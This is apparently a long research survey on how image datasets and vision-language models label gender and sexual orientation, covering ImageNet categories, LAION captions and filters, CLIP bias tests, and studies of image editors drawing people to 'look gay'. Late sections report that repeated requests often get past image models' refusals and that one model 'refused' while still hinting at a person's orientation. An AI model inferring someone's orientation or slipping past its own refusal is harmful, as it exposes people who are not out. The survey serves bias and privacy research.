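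For gender, the team had workers label 13,900 pictures "Male", "Female" or "Unsure". The team meant "Unsure" to cover both unclear pictures and people with varied gender expression, so it can't be used to count either group separately. Workers used it most for two categories in which gender is hard to see: "birth" (58.2% of pictures), which contains newborn babies, and "scuba diver" (16.5%), which contains people in masks and wetsuits. The team decided not to release the labels for individual pictures, because a wrong label could distress the person shown.

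### What remained after the clean-up

The team released a revised ImageNet in 2021 with the 158 approved person categories. Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* that 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories were still in it, because ImageNet often filed one picture under several labels. Some changes were harmless, such as the loss of "songstress" from a picture still labelled "singer". But pictures once labelled "cover girl" remained under "G-string", and pictures once labelled "lover" remained under "bosom".

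The approved categories also include "daughter", "father", "sister" and "mother", which a picture can't establish, and "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking. Luccioni and Crawford ask why a woman holding a child should be labeled a "mother". They call the underlying practice "automated essentialism", meaning the use of software to sort people into fixed identities by appearance, and argue that deleting words can't fix it.

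They are right that the review left this practice in place, but it also marked sorting people by sexual orientation as unsuitable for an image dataset. The labels that remain are mostly jobs, activities and family roles. These still carry assumptions about gender, since "mother" and "father" do not cover a parent who is neither a man nor a woman.

Later researchers have kept borrowing from the same list. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark that tests whether vision software works equally well for different groups of people, began with every category under "person" in WordNet. Its designers kept only those that overlapped with ImageNet, so that existing models could be tested without retraining, and ended up with 52, mainly occupations and pastimes. Reusing a list for compatibility is sensible, but it means that each new dataset tends to inherit the gaps of the last one.

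### How researchers define and record gender

ImageNet's labels for people were a by-product of collecting nouns, but in face datasets someone usually added a gender field on purpose. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined 58 papers to find out what researchers mean by gender when they build software to recognise it. The papers were published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading venues for pattern recognition research. Some aimed to improve gender recognition, and the others used it to test a more general method.

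Keyes read each paper for signs that it treated gender as binary (having two categories), immutable (impossible to change) or physiological (based on visible features of the body).

| Treated gender as | Papers focused on gender | Other papers | All 58 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 92.9% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Immutable | 71.4% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Physiological | 82.1% | 40.0% | 60.3% |

Most of the papers that did not treat gender as immutable never discussed whether it can change, and those that gave the body less weight often relied on other signs, such as lipstick.

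The binary figure is the most reliable of the three, because anyone can check whether a dataset has only "male" and "female" labels. The figure for immutability depends more on interpretation. In one paper, researchers found that their software had labelled a picture female and wrote that they suspected "a man in a wig". Keyes reasonably takes this to mean that they never considered that the person might be trans. Keyes counted another paper as treating gender as immutable partly because it listed gender with age and race as "biological traits". This is weaker evidence, because age is on the same list and is not immutable.

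Keyes also examined 12 papers from research on how people use technology that had used gender recognition software to study subjects such as social media. None described the software's definition of gender or mentioned it as a limitation. One paper compared the software's labels with words such as "wife" and "dad" in Twitter users' profiles and found that they agreed for 82% of the women and 86% of the men. The test could measure errors only among people who fit the two labels.

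For *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020), Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues collected 277 recent papers on face analysis, identified the image databases those papers mentioned, and read the documentation for 92 of them. Of those 92 databases, 33 had a gender label for every picture, 25 gave only overall figures such as the percentage of women, and 34 recorded neither gender nor race. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the 2019 audit of commercial services.

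All but one of the 33 databases used two values for gender, though the names of those values varied. The exception, a database of facial expressions, had 5% of its faces labeled "unsure". One database of public figures had labels for "male" and "attractive woman", but none for "female" or "attractive man". Another used family roles such as "son" and "daughter".

Only four of the 33 datasets described how the gender labels were assigned, and only two of those cited a source for the categories. Those two, IBM's Diversity in Faces and the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, both acknowledged that using only two categories was a limitation. IBM also offered a score between 0 and 1 in place of a plain label, but a scale from male to female can place a non-binary person only between the two, which doesn't suit someone who has no gender or whose gender is unrelated to that scale.

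The databases varied far more in how they recorded race than gender. One had only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", while another had seven categories. Their builders evidently had to think about which racial categories to use, even if they rarely explained the choice. The gender labels were nearly uniform and came without explanation, which suggests that most builders treated two genders as a convention that needed no decision, though this is an inference because they didn't state their reasons.

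Newer papers are often more open about the limits of using two gender labels, but still use them. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) describes an audit in which three annotators labeled each person as a man or a woman by majority vote, and acknowledges that this is a "limited view". *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) examines a popular collection of celebrity portraits in which gender is a single yes-or-no attribute called "Male". The paper treats this as perceived gender and notes that the documentation has little information about who assigned the labels or how they handled ambiguous cases.

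A classifier's categories can also carry over into new data. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) tests whether software that estimates where people are looking works equally well for different groups. Two existing datasets lacked the gender labels this required, so the researchers ran FairFace, a classifier with two gender categories, on the faces, and a human annotator corrected its apparent mistakes. The annotator could mark a person's ethnicity "Unsure", but the description of the procedure lists only "male" and "female" for gender.

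### Two perceived genders in LAION-400M

The largest recent example is the annotation of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Girrbach and colleagues had three vision-language models sort a sample of three million cropped images of people into "female", "male", "mixed" (a crop containing people of different genders) and "unclear". They then selected 100,000 examples to train and test their own classifier, using only those on which all three models agreed for every class except "mixed".

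This selection makes sense for getting clean data, but the people whose appearance led the models to disagree were the least likely to be in the training set. The classifier learned "male" and "female" from clear cases and then applied them to everyone. Two people checked 648 of its labels and found no case where it had confused male and female, though it sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. The label "unclear" was used for missing evidence rather than for a third gender.

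Girrbach and colleagues use two genders partly because they think visual cues can't reveal a non-binary identity. Their practical reason is that automatic methods are bad at labelling anyone "nonbinary". They cite the earlier test in which a model almost never used that word, and add that human annotators used it for under 1% of people in FACET.

The practical reason for omitting "nonbinary" is weaker than the argument about visual cues. In a dataset this large, a small percentage can still be a group large enough to matter, since even half of 1% of 200 million figures is a million. The reason is also partly circular, because models seldom output "nonbinary", so researchers leave it out of the labels, and the next models have no examples to learn from. Girrbach and colleagues concede that the omission adds to the erasure of nonbinary people. They release the gender labels only on request,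 prohibit their use for surveillance and profiling, and recommend that future datasets let people state their own gender.

Because the labels don't identify any non-binary people, nobody can use them to measure how training data affects the words that models associate with non-binary people. Girrbach and colleagues studied this effect for women and men. They measured how often words such as "sailor" appear in the captions of pictures of each gender, then compared the results with how strongly models associate those words with that gender. For models trained on LAION-400M or similar data, a straight-line fit to the training data explained roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' bias, which is good evidence that patterns in training data carry over into models.

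### From a label list to a deployed model

A list of labels shows which categories its makers inherited or thought worth sorting by. ImageNet includes "bisexual" mostly because its makers inherited the label, while a gender column in a face database shows that someone wanted to sort people by gender, even if they used two values only out of habit. Neither the label nor the column shows what a particular product returns when a customer uploads a photograph.

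Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models in a popular public library to trace how far ImageNet's old categories had spread. Only one used the cleaned version from 2021, although developers had trained 20 of the models after its release. Another 24 used the original version from 2011, 38 used versions kept by Google or Microsoft, and two used a reduced version with about half the categories. Microsoft's version still had the categories that the ImageNet team had deleted, and Google's was the 2011 list with two additions.

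Even so, a developer who downloads one of these models to detect tumours or sort parcels usually replaces its last layer, which holds the list of labels, and trains a new one for that task. This removes the label "bisexual", but the earlier layers keep whatever they learned from the old pictures, including any stereotypes. Luccioni and Crawford add that they can't know how many commercial systems have used ImageNet or how far its classifications have spread.

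Image-text models learn from captions and have no fixed list of labels, so deleting "bisexual" from ImageNet would not prevent such a model from learning the word from LAION-400M. Researchers have also examined how often captions in LAION-400M put queer terms beside sexual content.

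## Tests of models that match pictures to phrases

CLIP and similar models have no fixed list of labels, so anyone can use them to score a photograph against any phrase, including "a gay man" or "a non-binary person". This makes the models easy to test but their output easy to misread, because a phrase's share of the probability depends on the other phrases the tester chose.

### How the list of phrases shapes the answer

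CLIP has two neural networks, one that turns pictures into vectors (ordered lists of numbers) and one that does the same for captions. Training adjusts both networks on batches of captioned pictures so that each picture's vector points in much the same direction as its own caption's vector, and in a different direction from the vectors of the other captions in the batch. This procedure does not check whether the captions are true.

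For a new picture with vector $x$, the cosine similarity to a phrase with vector $t_i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{x \cdot t_i}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert t_i \rVert}$$

The softmax then turns these similarities into shares. With $1/\tau$ at 100 again, and invented scores for a portrait of a man, the shares look like this:

| Phrase | Similarity | Share with two phrases | Share with three phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
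| "a straight man" | 0.230 | 62% | 16% |
| "a gay man" | 0.225 | 38% | 10% |
| "a man" | 0.245 | – | 74% |

The ratio between two shares depends only on the similarities of those two phrases:

$$\frac{p_{\text{straight}}}{p_{\text{gay}}} = e^{100(0.230 - 0.225)} = e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$$

That ratio is the same in both columns. But the output looks like an inference about the man's orientation when the user lists two phrases, and is mostly "a man" when the user lists three. The picture is the same, so the apparent inference comes from the user's list.

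The 2021 evaluation of CLIP shows how large this effect can be with real pictures. Agarwal and colleagues had CLIP classify 10,000 portraits using 21 labels: 14 for men and women of seven races, three related to crime and four for non-human things. When they added the label "child", the share of three-to-nine-year-olds put in a crime or non-human class fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. The share of teenagers halved, and the share of people in their thirties, whom the new label didn't fit, barely changed (13.9% to 13.4%). So most of the young children in those classes had been put there because the original list had no ordinary word for them.

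The list of labels can't explain why CLIP put 16.5% of the male faces but only 9.8% of the female faces into a crime-related class. The labels were the same for both groups, so the difference must come from the model or the portraits. None of the labels referred to sexual orientation, so the evaluation is evidence about how the choice of labels affects classification, but not about how CLIP treats gay people.

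### The words closest to pictures of gay and straight people

Janghorbani and de Melo (2023), in *Multi-Modal Bias*, included sexual orientation in their dataset, MMBias. It has 250 Flickr pictures for each of its groups, among them "homosexual" and "heterosexual", while an earlier collection had fewer than 20 for each group of this kind. For each group, the researchers searched Flickr with 10 to 12 keywords and took the 1,000 most relevant results. Annotators removed irrelevant, explicit or private pictures, and the researchers drew 250 at random from the rest. They then had CLIP match the pictures to 60 positive and 60 negative words.

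The 15 words closest to the "heterosexual" pictures were all positive, led by "love", "loved" and "cherished". Of the 15 closest to the "homosexual" pictures, 11 were negative, including "offend", "vulgar" and "perverse".

The second list is more mixed than those examples suggest. It also includes "admirable", "respectful" and "fabulous", and "admirable" (21.4) scored between "offend" (22.1) and "vulgar" (21.0). The scores appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100. If so, "admirable" and "vulgar" are 0.004 apart, as are "love" and "loved" on the other list. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, but the contrast between an entirely positive list and a mostly negative one is harder to dismiss.

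Some of the negative words, such as "prejudice", "oppression" and "hateful", may describe what happens to gay people rather than the people themselves. CLIP also responds to writing inside pictures, so a placard against hatred could move a picture closer to "hateful". *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) describes earlier research that found a unit in CLIP that responds both to the written word "spider" and to people dressed as Spider-Man. "Vulgar" and "perverse" are harder to explain this way.

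To put a number on the contrast, Janghorbani and de Melo calculated an effect size. Each picture $w$ gets a score $\phi(w)$, its average similarity to the positive words minus its average similarity to the negative ones. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the pictures together:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\phi_{\text{straight}} - \operatorname{mean}\,\phi_{\text{gay}}}{\operatorname{std}\,\phi_{\text{all}}}$$

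The result was $d = 1.67$ in favour of the "heterosexual" pictures, where the maximum for two groups of equal size is 2. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a random "heterosexual" picture leans more towards the positive words than a random "homosexual" one about 98% of the time.

Such a clean separation suggests that the two sets of pictures differ in subject as well as in the orientation of the people shown. Few people tag an ordinary photograph "heterosexual", so the keywords for straight people may mostly return affectionate couples, while those for gay people may also return marches and protests. Janghorbani and de Melo acknowledge that the pictures contain many stereotypes and don't represent the groups. Their 1.67 therefore reflects both CLIP's associations and Flickr users' tagging habits. Pictures of gay and straight couples in the same poses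 and settings would isolate the model's contribution much better.

Two further tests examined parts of the model separately. One used no pictures and compared phrases of the form "This is a … person" and related terms with the positive and negative words. The effect size was 0.93. Flickr's pictures can't explain this result, so it is the better evidence that CLIP itself links words for gay people with unpleasant ones. However, the test used about 20 phrases per group, which the researchers collected from a website of related words.

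The other test used only pictures and gave an effect size of 1.46. It compared the two groups with pleasant pictures, including ones of love and babies, and with unpleasant pictures. If the "heterosexual" set has more couples and families, this comparison would favour that set regardless of what CLIP had learned about gay people.

Janghorbani and de Melo also tested ALBEF and ViLT, two models that process a picture and a text together and estimate the probability that they match. The gaps were 0.07 and 0.10, also in favour of the "heterosexual" pictures. These are differences in probability, so they can't be compared with CLIP's effect sizes. The same models' gaps between Christian and Muslim pictures were several times larger (0.37 and 0.45).

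The researchers then tried to reduce CLIP's bias without retraining it. They deleted 54 positions, about a tenth of each vector, that contributed to the effect size but carried little information about what a picture showed. The effect size for orientation fell from 1.67 to 0.92, which lowers the 98% to about 77% if we again assume a normal distribution. Accuracy at classifying the MMBias pictures fell by only 1.1%. So a developer can weaken the model's link between gay people and unpleasant words while barely reducing its ability to sort pictures into "homosexual" and "heterosexual".

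MMBias has no separate group for bisexual people or for any gender identity. The paper also uses "homosexual" and "LGBTQ" for the same 250 pictures, so its "LGBTQ" results shouldn't be read as covering bisexual, trans or non-binary people.

### "Nonbinary" as one option among four

The largest test that gave a model "nonbinary" as an answer option used AI-generated pictures of people. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* used five image generators to produce about 3.2 million pictures from prompts that began with phrases such as "a person", "someone" or "a colleague". Other software found and cropped each figure. The vision-language model InternVL2-8B then answered a multiple-choice question about the figure's gender, with the options shuffled to stop it from favouring a particular letter.

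In the main analysis, the options were "female", "male" and "unclear/cannot tell". When the researchers repeated the question with "nonbinary" as a fourth option, InternVL2-8B chose it for 332 of 5,675,715 figures, or about 0.006%. Both lists included "unclear/cannot tell", so the model didn't have to call an ambiguous figure male or female, as it did with the two-phrase list in the worked example.

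The result depends on the pictures as well as the model. Let $v$ be the share of figures that an onlooker might take for non-binary, and $h$ the rate at which the model outputs "nonbinary" for those figures. If it never uses the word for anyone else, then

$$v \times h \approx 0.00006$$

The count fits two different cases. One figure in a hundred might look non-binary, with the model using the word for 0.6% of those figures, or one in ten thousand might, with the model using it for more than half of them. Nobody measured $v$, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

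There is some reason to think $v$ was low. The researchers say that current generators don't produce distinct features that clearly indicate non-binary gender. Ghosh and Caliskan's *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures for "a person" with those for "a man", "a woman" and "a person of nonbinary gender". According to the summary in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the pictures for "a person" were most like those of light-skinned Western men and least like those of non-binary or non-Western people. Ghosh and Caliskan measured similarity partly with CLIP, which has biases of its own, but they also judged pairs of pictures by eye.

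InternVL2-8B agreed with human annotators on 228 of 229 real single-person photographs in *VisoGender*, but this check used only masculine and feminine labels, so a model that never output "nonbinary" could get a perfect score.

To measure separately how the model assigns labels, researchers could repeat the four-option question with photographs of people who have said publicly that they are non-binary and agreed to take part. Even then, a low count of "nonbinary" answers wouldn't necessarily be an error, since a photograph can't settle a person's identity and "unclear/cannot tell" is a reasonable answer. It would be more worrying if the model used "nonbinary" for people with short hair and piercings and "female" for everyone else in the group.

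### What the captions contain

OpenAI has not released the 400 million captioned pictures on which it trained CLIP, but it has said that it found them by searching the web with a list of words and names from Wikipedia and WordNet, the database that also supplied ImageNet's categories. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), OpenAI allowed each entry at most 20,000 pictures so that common words would not dominate. Since the list covered all of WordNet's entries, it must have included "bisexual". For CLIP, however, OpenAI used the word only as a search term, so nobody had to decide which pictures it described.

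Researchers can inspect LAION-400M, which volunteers built as a public counterpart. Its captions are alt text, the description in a web page's code that screen readers use when someone can't see the picture, but many site owners write alt text to attract search engines instead. Shortly after the release, harmless queries in a search tool for the dataset returned pornographic pictures, as Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe reported in *Multimodal datasets* (2021).

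In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) looked at queer identity terms in LAION-400M. They used one classifier to assign topics to the captions and another to detect sexual content in the pictures. Many of the topics most closely associated with words for sexual identities were sexual. "Transsexual", which the researchers describe as generally derogatory, also had strong sexual associations.

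The same was true of "heterosexuality", whose top topic was "LGBT Porn". Díaz and colleagues take this as a sign that the word belongs to a subgenre of pornographic videos. It also shows that a neutral-sounding word can have an unusual meaning in a caption dataset. A wedding photographer has little reason to write "heterosexuality" under a picture of a bride and groom, so most captions containing the word come from other sources.

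Díaz and colleagues calculate that removing sexual content from the dataset could delete nearly half the instances of some identity terms. They suggest adding other pictures to compensate, or keeping the sexual text and tagging it as sexual. They present the analysis as a toy example of a dataset audit. It doesn't include a trained model, so it can't show how much the captions affect a model's output.

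Some captions are hostile rather than sexual. mxeddie (2024), in *What's in my big data?*, found the phrase "trans-identified" 32 times in LAION's captions, a tiny number for a dataset of that size. Some opponents of trans rights use the phrase to deny that trans people are the gender they say they are. The more plausible concern is that the same photograph of a trans woman can appear several times, sometimes with a neutral word and sometimes with a slur. A model trained on all the copies may learn to treat the words as nearly equivalent, so that even a respectful prompt brings up hostile associations. mxeddie offers this as a possible explanation but did not test it.

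Captions are probably one source of the MMBias results, but no study has traced the connection for sexual orientation. Girrbach and colleagues traced bias from captions into models for women and men. They also tried race and ethnicity, but called the results inconclusive because too few of the words they studied appeared with pictures of people who aren't white. Openly gay or non-binary people would be even harder to study this way, since no annotation of the dataset identifies them.

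MMBias tested OpenAI's CLIP, but most of the caption evidence comes from LAION. LAION's builders used CLIP to decide which pairs of pictures and captions to keep, so an association in LAION-400M may result partly from CLIP and not just from what web users write.

### Which captions the filters remove

Much of the alt text on web pictures is useless, and some of it is just the word "blank", so dataset builders filter the pictures. They usually use CLIP to score each picture against its caption and discard the pair if the cosine similarity is below a threshold, which was 0.3 for LAION-400M.

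Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, tested this method on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a collection that researchers use to compare filters. They set the threshold at 0.243, which keeps the top 30%, and checked how often captions with particular identity words passed. Captions containing "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" were much less likely to pass than captions with other identity words. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time.

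An earlier study found a similar pattern in a text dataset whose builders removed pages containing banned words. That pattern is easier to understand, because "lesbian" often appears on pornographic sites and a crude list of banned words will also catch harmless pages. CLIP has no such list, and nobody trained it to detect offensive content.

One possible explanation is that orientation is seldom visible. If the caption "gay mayor opens library" accompanies a picture of someone cutting a ribbon, "gay" matches nothing in the picture and may lower the similarity. A picture of rainbow flags captioned "gay pride parade" wouldn't have this problem. If so, the filter removes pictures of gay people doing ordinary things and keeps those that fit a visual stereotype. A model trained on the filtered data would then learn a stronger link between the word and the stereotype than exists on the web.

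Hong and colleagues didn't test this explanation for orientation, but their results for gender fit it. The filter was more likely to keep captions with "queen" or "girl" if they also had words for women, and captions with "technology" or "career" if they also had words for men. Hong and colleagues conclude that the filter selects for a stereotypical match between picture and text rather than general quality.

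The researchers mostly acknowledge the weaknesses of their method. A word in a caption only roughly indicates who is in the picture. They dropped "black" and "white" from the analysis because those words usually described clothes. "Straight" must have a similar problem, since it can describe hair or jeans, so their figures don't allow a clean comparison of gay and straight people. Captions about LGBTQ people may also come from websites that write worse alt text, in which case the filter would be responding to the quality of the writing.

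Some datasets then go through a second filter for visual appeal. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined software that was used to help select a subset of LAION's collection by rating how attractive pictures are. Pictures with captions mentioning LGBTQ people or men were more likely to fall below the stricter cut-off of 6.5, while those mentioning women were more likely to pass. The software gave high ratings to pictures from websites that independent artists and photographers use, so the gap may partly reflect differences between studio portraits and news photographs.

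One filter was meant to remove bad captions and the other unattractive pictures, but both reduced the number of pictures with these words. The builders don't appear to have targeted LGBTQ people. The reductions are fairly good evidence that the builders didn't check whom the filters would exclude, but only weak evidence about anyone's attitudes.

### Why the default has no label

Caption writers usually leave out what they expect readers to assume. Linguists call a form that includes the extra information "marked" and the plain form "unmarked". "Lioness" is marked for sex, while "lion" can mean either the male or the species. Wolfe and Caliskan cite the linguist Linda Waugh, who extended the idea to social categories, treating homosexuality as marked and heterosexuality as unmarked. A newspaper may call someone a "gay footballer", for example, but rarely a "straight footballer".

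Wolfe and Caliskan tested whether CLIP had learned this pattern for race, gender and age. They took 86,744 portraits from FairFace, a dataset with roughly balanced racial groups, and scored each one's similarity to "a photo of a person" and to more specific phrases, such as "a photo of a Black person". They counted a portrait as unmarked if "a photo of a person" scored highest.

| Specific labels on offer | Group | Portraits for which "a photo of a person" scored highest |
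|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | White | 47.9% |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, Latino | 5.0% or less in each group |
| Gender | Men | 26.7% |
| Gender | Women | 15.2% |
| Age | 30 to 39 | 57.9% |
| Age | Over 70 | 6.7% |

CLIP was therefore far more likely to omit race for white people than for almost anyone else. It also omitted gender more often for men than for women, though this gap was much smaller. It still matched men to a gendered phrase nearly three-quarters of the time, so being unmarked is a matter of degree.

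A later test, *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), directly compared "a photo of a person" with "a photo of a white person". The plain phrase was the better match for 51.15%, 54.12% and 32.58% of the white faces in three datasets. White was again the default category, though the size of the effect evidently depends on the pictures.

Neither study tested sexual orientation, but markedness predicts what such a test would find. Because captions rarely call anyone straight, a portrait of a straight man should match "a man" better than "a straight man", as in the worked example. A low score for "a straight man" would then reflect how rarely people write the phrase, not whether the man is straight. Markedness also explains how "heterosexuality" could end up associated with pornography in LAION-400M, where ordinary captions for straight couples don't use the word.

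InternVL2-8B almost never used the label "nonbinary", even though the term is clearly marked and marked identities should attract labels. Markedness affects the words people choose once they know or assume something about a person. A caption writer who doesn't know that someone is non-binary will write "man", "woman" or "person", and the model will learn to use the same words for people who look similar.

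A direct test for orientation would be easy to run. Researchers could collect pictures of same-sex and different-sex couples who have described their own orientation, match them for pose and setting, and score each picture against "a photo of a couple", "a photo of a straight couple", "a photo of a gay couple" and "a photo of a bisexual couple". If "a photo of a couple" scored highest much more often for the different-sex couples, they would be CLIP's default. The pictures of bisexual people in both sets would also show how CLIP labels orientation when its only evidence, the apparent genders of the two partners, doesn't reveal it.

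## Tests of chatbots and image editors

Chatbots and image editors are harder to test than CLIP because they can refuse requests. A model that refuses to classify someone as gay or not may still associate being gay with a fixed appearance, and that association can affect its output for other kinds of requests.

### Refusing to guess but agreeing to edit

Datta and colleagues looked for such a pattern in two image models, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image. They used AI-generated portraits, 334 from each of three collections, because they had ethical objections to making such edits to photos of real people at scale. They gave each model eight requests per face, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic labels and two orientations. A typical request was "Make the person in the photo look Hispanic and gay", followed by instructions not to add people, flags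 or symbols.

These models refused to guess one person's sexual orientation, and they refused more than 90% of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay. They refused far less often when asked to edit photographs.

| Source of the faces | Requests to each model | OpenAI's model refused | Google's model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Face | 2,672 | 29.9% | 0.07% |
| MSFake | 2,672 | 16.6% | 0% |
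| HyperFace | 2,672 | 24.4% | 0.11% |
| Photographs of real people | 800 | 21.3% | 2.8% |

The last row comes from a small check with 100 real faces. For the generated faces, Google's model refused 5 of 8,016 requests and OpenAI's refused 1,896 (about 24%).

These figures count a request as refused only if five tries produced no picture. OpenAI's model sometimes refused a request on one try and carried it out on another, so it must have refused more than 24% of individual tries. If a model refuses a certain request three times in four, and each try is independent, the chance of getting the picture within five tries is

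$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76$$

A refusal that a user can usually get past by asking again offers little protection.

OpenAI's model refused requests containing "gay" more often than those containing "straight", and requests containing "Asian" or "Hispanic" more often than those containing "Black" or "White". Every request named both a race and an orientation, so the overall refusal rates reflect both labels. Each racial label appeared equally often with "gay" and "straight", so the gap between those two words' refusal rates measures the effect of the orientation label alone. Refusing more requests with "gay" may spare gay people some caricatures, but it also fits the pattern of markedness, in which "gay" is the sensitive word and "straight" the ordinary one.

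Some refusals still suggested an answer. In one reply to the two-person question, a model declined to choose but added that the second person "exhibits some features often associated with the LGBTQ community". Datta and colleagues list this reply as an example of a refusal, so the refusal rates for that question may overstate how often the models avoided guessing.

### Telling the edited faces apart

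Agreeing to a request doesn't prove that a model has a stereotype, since it could alter the face in much the same way whichever word the request contained. The classifiers that Datta and colleagues trained to separate the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones tested for this. On a balanced set of pictures,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g - s}{2}$$

where $g$ is the share of "gay" edits that the classifier labels "gay" and $s$ is the share of "straight" edits that it labels "gay". If a model drew both words the same way, $g$ and $s$ would be equal and the accuracy would be 50%, about what the classifiers got on two random halves of the same set. Their best result on the "gay" and "straight" edits, 88%, implies a gap of 76 percentage points.

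Refusals could have distorted the comparison for OpenAI's model, which refused more "gay" requests, so its "gay" pictures came from a slightly different mix of faces. The classifiers still separated the edits from two models that refused few or no requests. Their accuracy was 83% to 84% for Google's model, which refused almost nothing, and 84% and 90% for Qwen, a model that anyone can download, which refused nothing.

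Cropping the pictures to the face made little difference to accuracy (85%). Facial expression mattered more. In a sample of the OpenAI model's pictures, the "gay" and "straight" versions differed in how wide and how open the mouth was, and accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers kept only the pictures with middling expressions. Expression therefore explained some, but not all, of the difference between the two versions.

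For comparison, the researchers also asked Qwen to make people look as if they did or did not have a criminal record. A classifier could separate the results with only 54% or 61% accuracy, depending on the wording, so opposed words don't automatically produce recognisably different sets of faces.

Together these tests are good evidence of a stable stereotype, because the word "gay" changed many faces consistently in all three models. No gay people took part, so the tests provide no evidence about gay people themselves.

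Datta and colleagues see a tension between refusing to infer orientation and agreeing to draw it, and warn that refusal alone can be a "fig leaf". The tension is real but easy to overstate. An image editor asked to make someone "look gay" without adding flags or partners has little to draw except a stereotype, and a human illustrator could draw one without believing that orientation is visible. It would be more worrying if the stereotype affected a model's output when nobody had asked for it.

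### Hair, and careers in an imaginary novel

The researchers used Integrated Gradients to find out which parts of the face separated the two sets. This method moves step by step from a blank picture to the real one and adds up how much each pixel changes the classifier's score. They totalled the results by region. Hair accounted for about 49% of the total in female-presenting faces and 22% to 27% in male-presenting ones, where skin accounted for more than half.

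Datta and colleagues link this to the stereotype that lesbians have short hair, and to research on lesbians who felt pressure to cut their hair to be recognised as lesbians. That is plausible, but the method measures how much the hair mattered, not whether it got shorter. Measuring hair length in the two versions of each face would show whether it did. Long hair also fills more of a portrait, which could raise hair's share for women regardless of the request. Grooming is also a cue in real dating photographs, but the people in those photographs chose their own haircuts.

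The last test comes closer to showing that the models stereotype people without being prompted to. The researchers gave the edited pictures back to the two companies' models without mentioning the edits, and collected 28,472 short sketches of the people as characters in a novel, including their professions and hobbies. Jobs in fashion, clothing and the theatre were more common in sketches of the "gay" edits, and contact sports such as soccer in sketches of the "straight" ones. The models more often made male-presenting people jewellery designers and fashion stylists in the "gay" edits, and female-presenting people nurses in the "straight" edits.

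The comparison uses log-odds ratios, which measure how much more often a job appears in one set than in the other, so even a rare job can have a high ratio. The only sketch that the researchers print in full, of a face edited to look Hispanic and gay, describes an environmentalist named Javier who plays the guitar and goes running. The edits may also have changed clothes or styling, and a model might give a well-dressed man a job in fashion without any association with orientation. Still, a stereotype introduced during editing reappeared in the text, although the second request included neither "gay" nor "straight".

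The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Nearly all the faces were synthetic, and the only orientations tested were "gay" and "straight". The researchers used "gay" for women as well, so "lesbian" might have produced different pictures. The main tests ran from December 2025 to January 2026, on models that newer ones have since replaced. Informal repeats as late as August 2026 gave consistent results, but by March 2026 the web version of OpenAI's chatbot was declining such edits, while Google's still made them.

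### Guesses from the rest of the picture

Datta and colleagues banned partners and flags, the things in a photograph most likely to indicate orientation correctly. A person's photo album may show the same partner on six holidays, an anniversary cake and a Pride march. A chatbot can draw a conclusion from these without analysing the person's face, and it may well be right. This is probably a greater danger to someone who is not out than software that infers orientation from the shape of a jaw.

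Several recent benchmarks test how well models build a profile from such clues. For *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 251 volunteers for ten photographs each and for the true answers on 12 attributes. In their system, HolmesEye, one model describes the photographs singly and in groups of three. Another combines the descriptions and generates follow-up questions about missing information. HolmesEye took about 3.5 minutes per person, compared with 11.5 for human analysts, and outperformed them on abstract traits such as personality type.

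The 12 attributes include age, sex, region, income, occupation, health and leadership tendency, but not sexual orientation or gender identity. The researchers give sex as an example of an attribute that may be directly visible.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also used 12 attributes, for more than 500 invented social media users. The list includes sex, religion and relationship, but again omits sexual orientation and gender identity. Google's Gemini scored 99.82 out of 100 on sex. One model had assigned each user a sex, and another had drawn the pictures to match the user's profile and posts. Gemini was therefore recognising how an image generator draws men and women, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would infer the sex of real people.

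*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list, with 36 attributes ranging from fingerprints to bank cards. The list includes gender, under identity documents, as well as religious beliefs and social relationships. It omits sexual orientation, although the researchers drew on Article 9 of the EU's data protection law, which names orientation as a kind of data needing special protection. They say they left out ambiguous or poorly defined categories, which may be the reason. It would also be hard to justify asking volunteers for albums that reveal their orientation, though this matters less for a benchmark like *MultiPriv*, in which the people are synthetic.

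These three benchmarks provide no accuracy figure for guessing orientation or gender identity from context. *MultiPriv* shows why a refusal is weak evidence that a model can't make such a guess. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 45% of the questions that required linking clues to a person, but answered 91% of the rest correctly. The questions it answered may have been easier, but it clearly could make such links. It also refused less often when set to reason briefly (30%) than when set to reason at length (68%).

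### What the companies' rules cover

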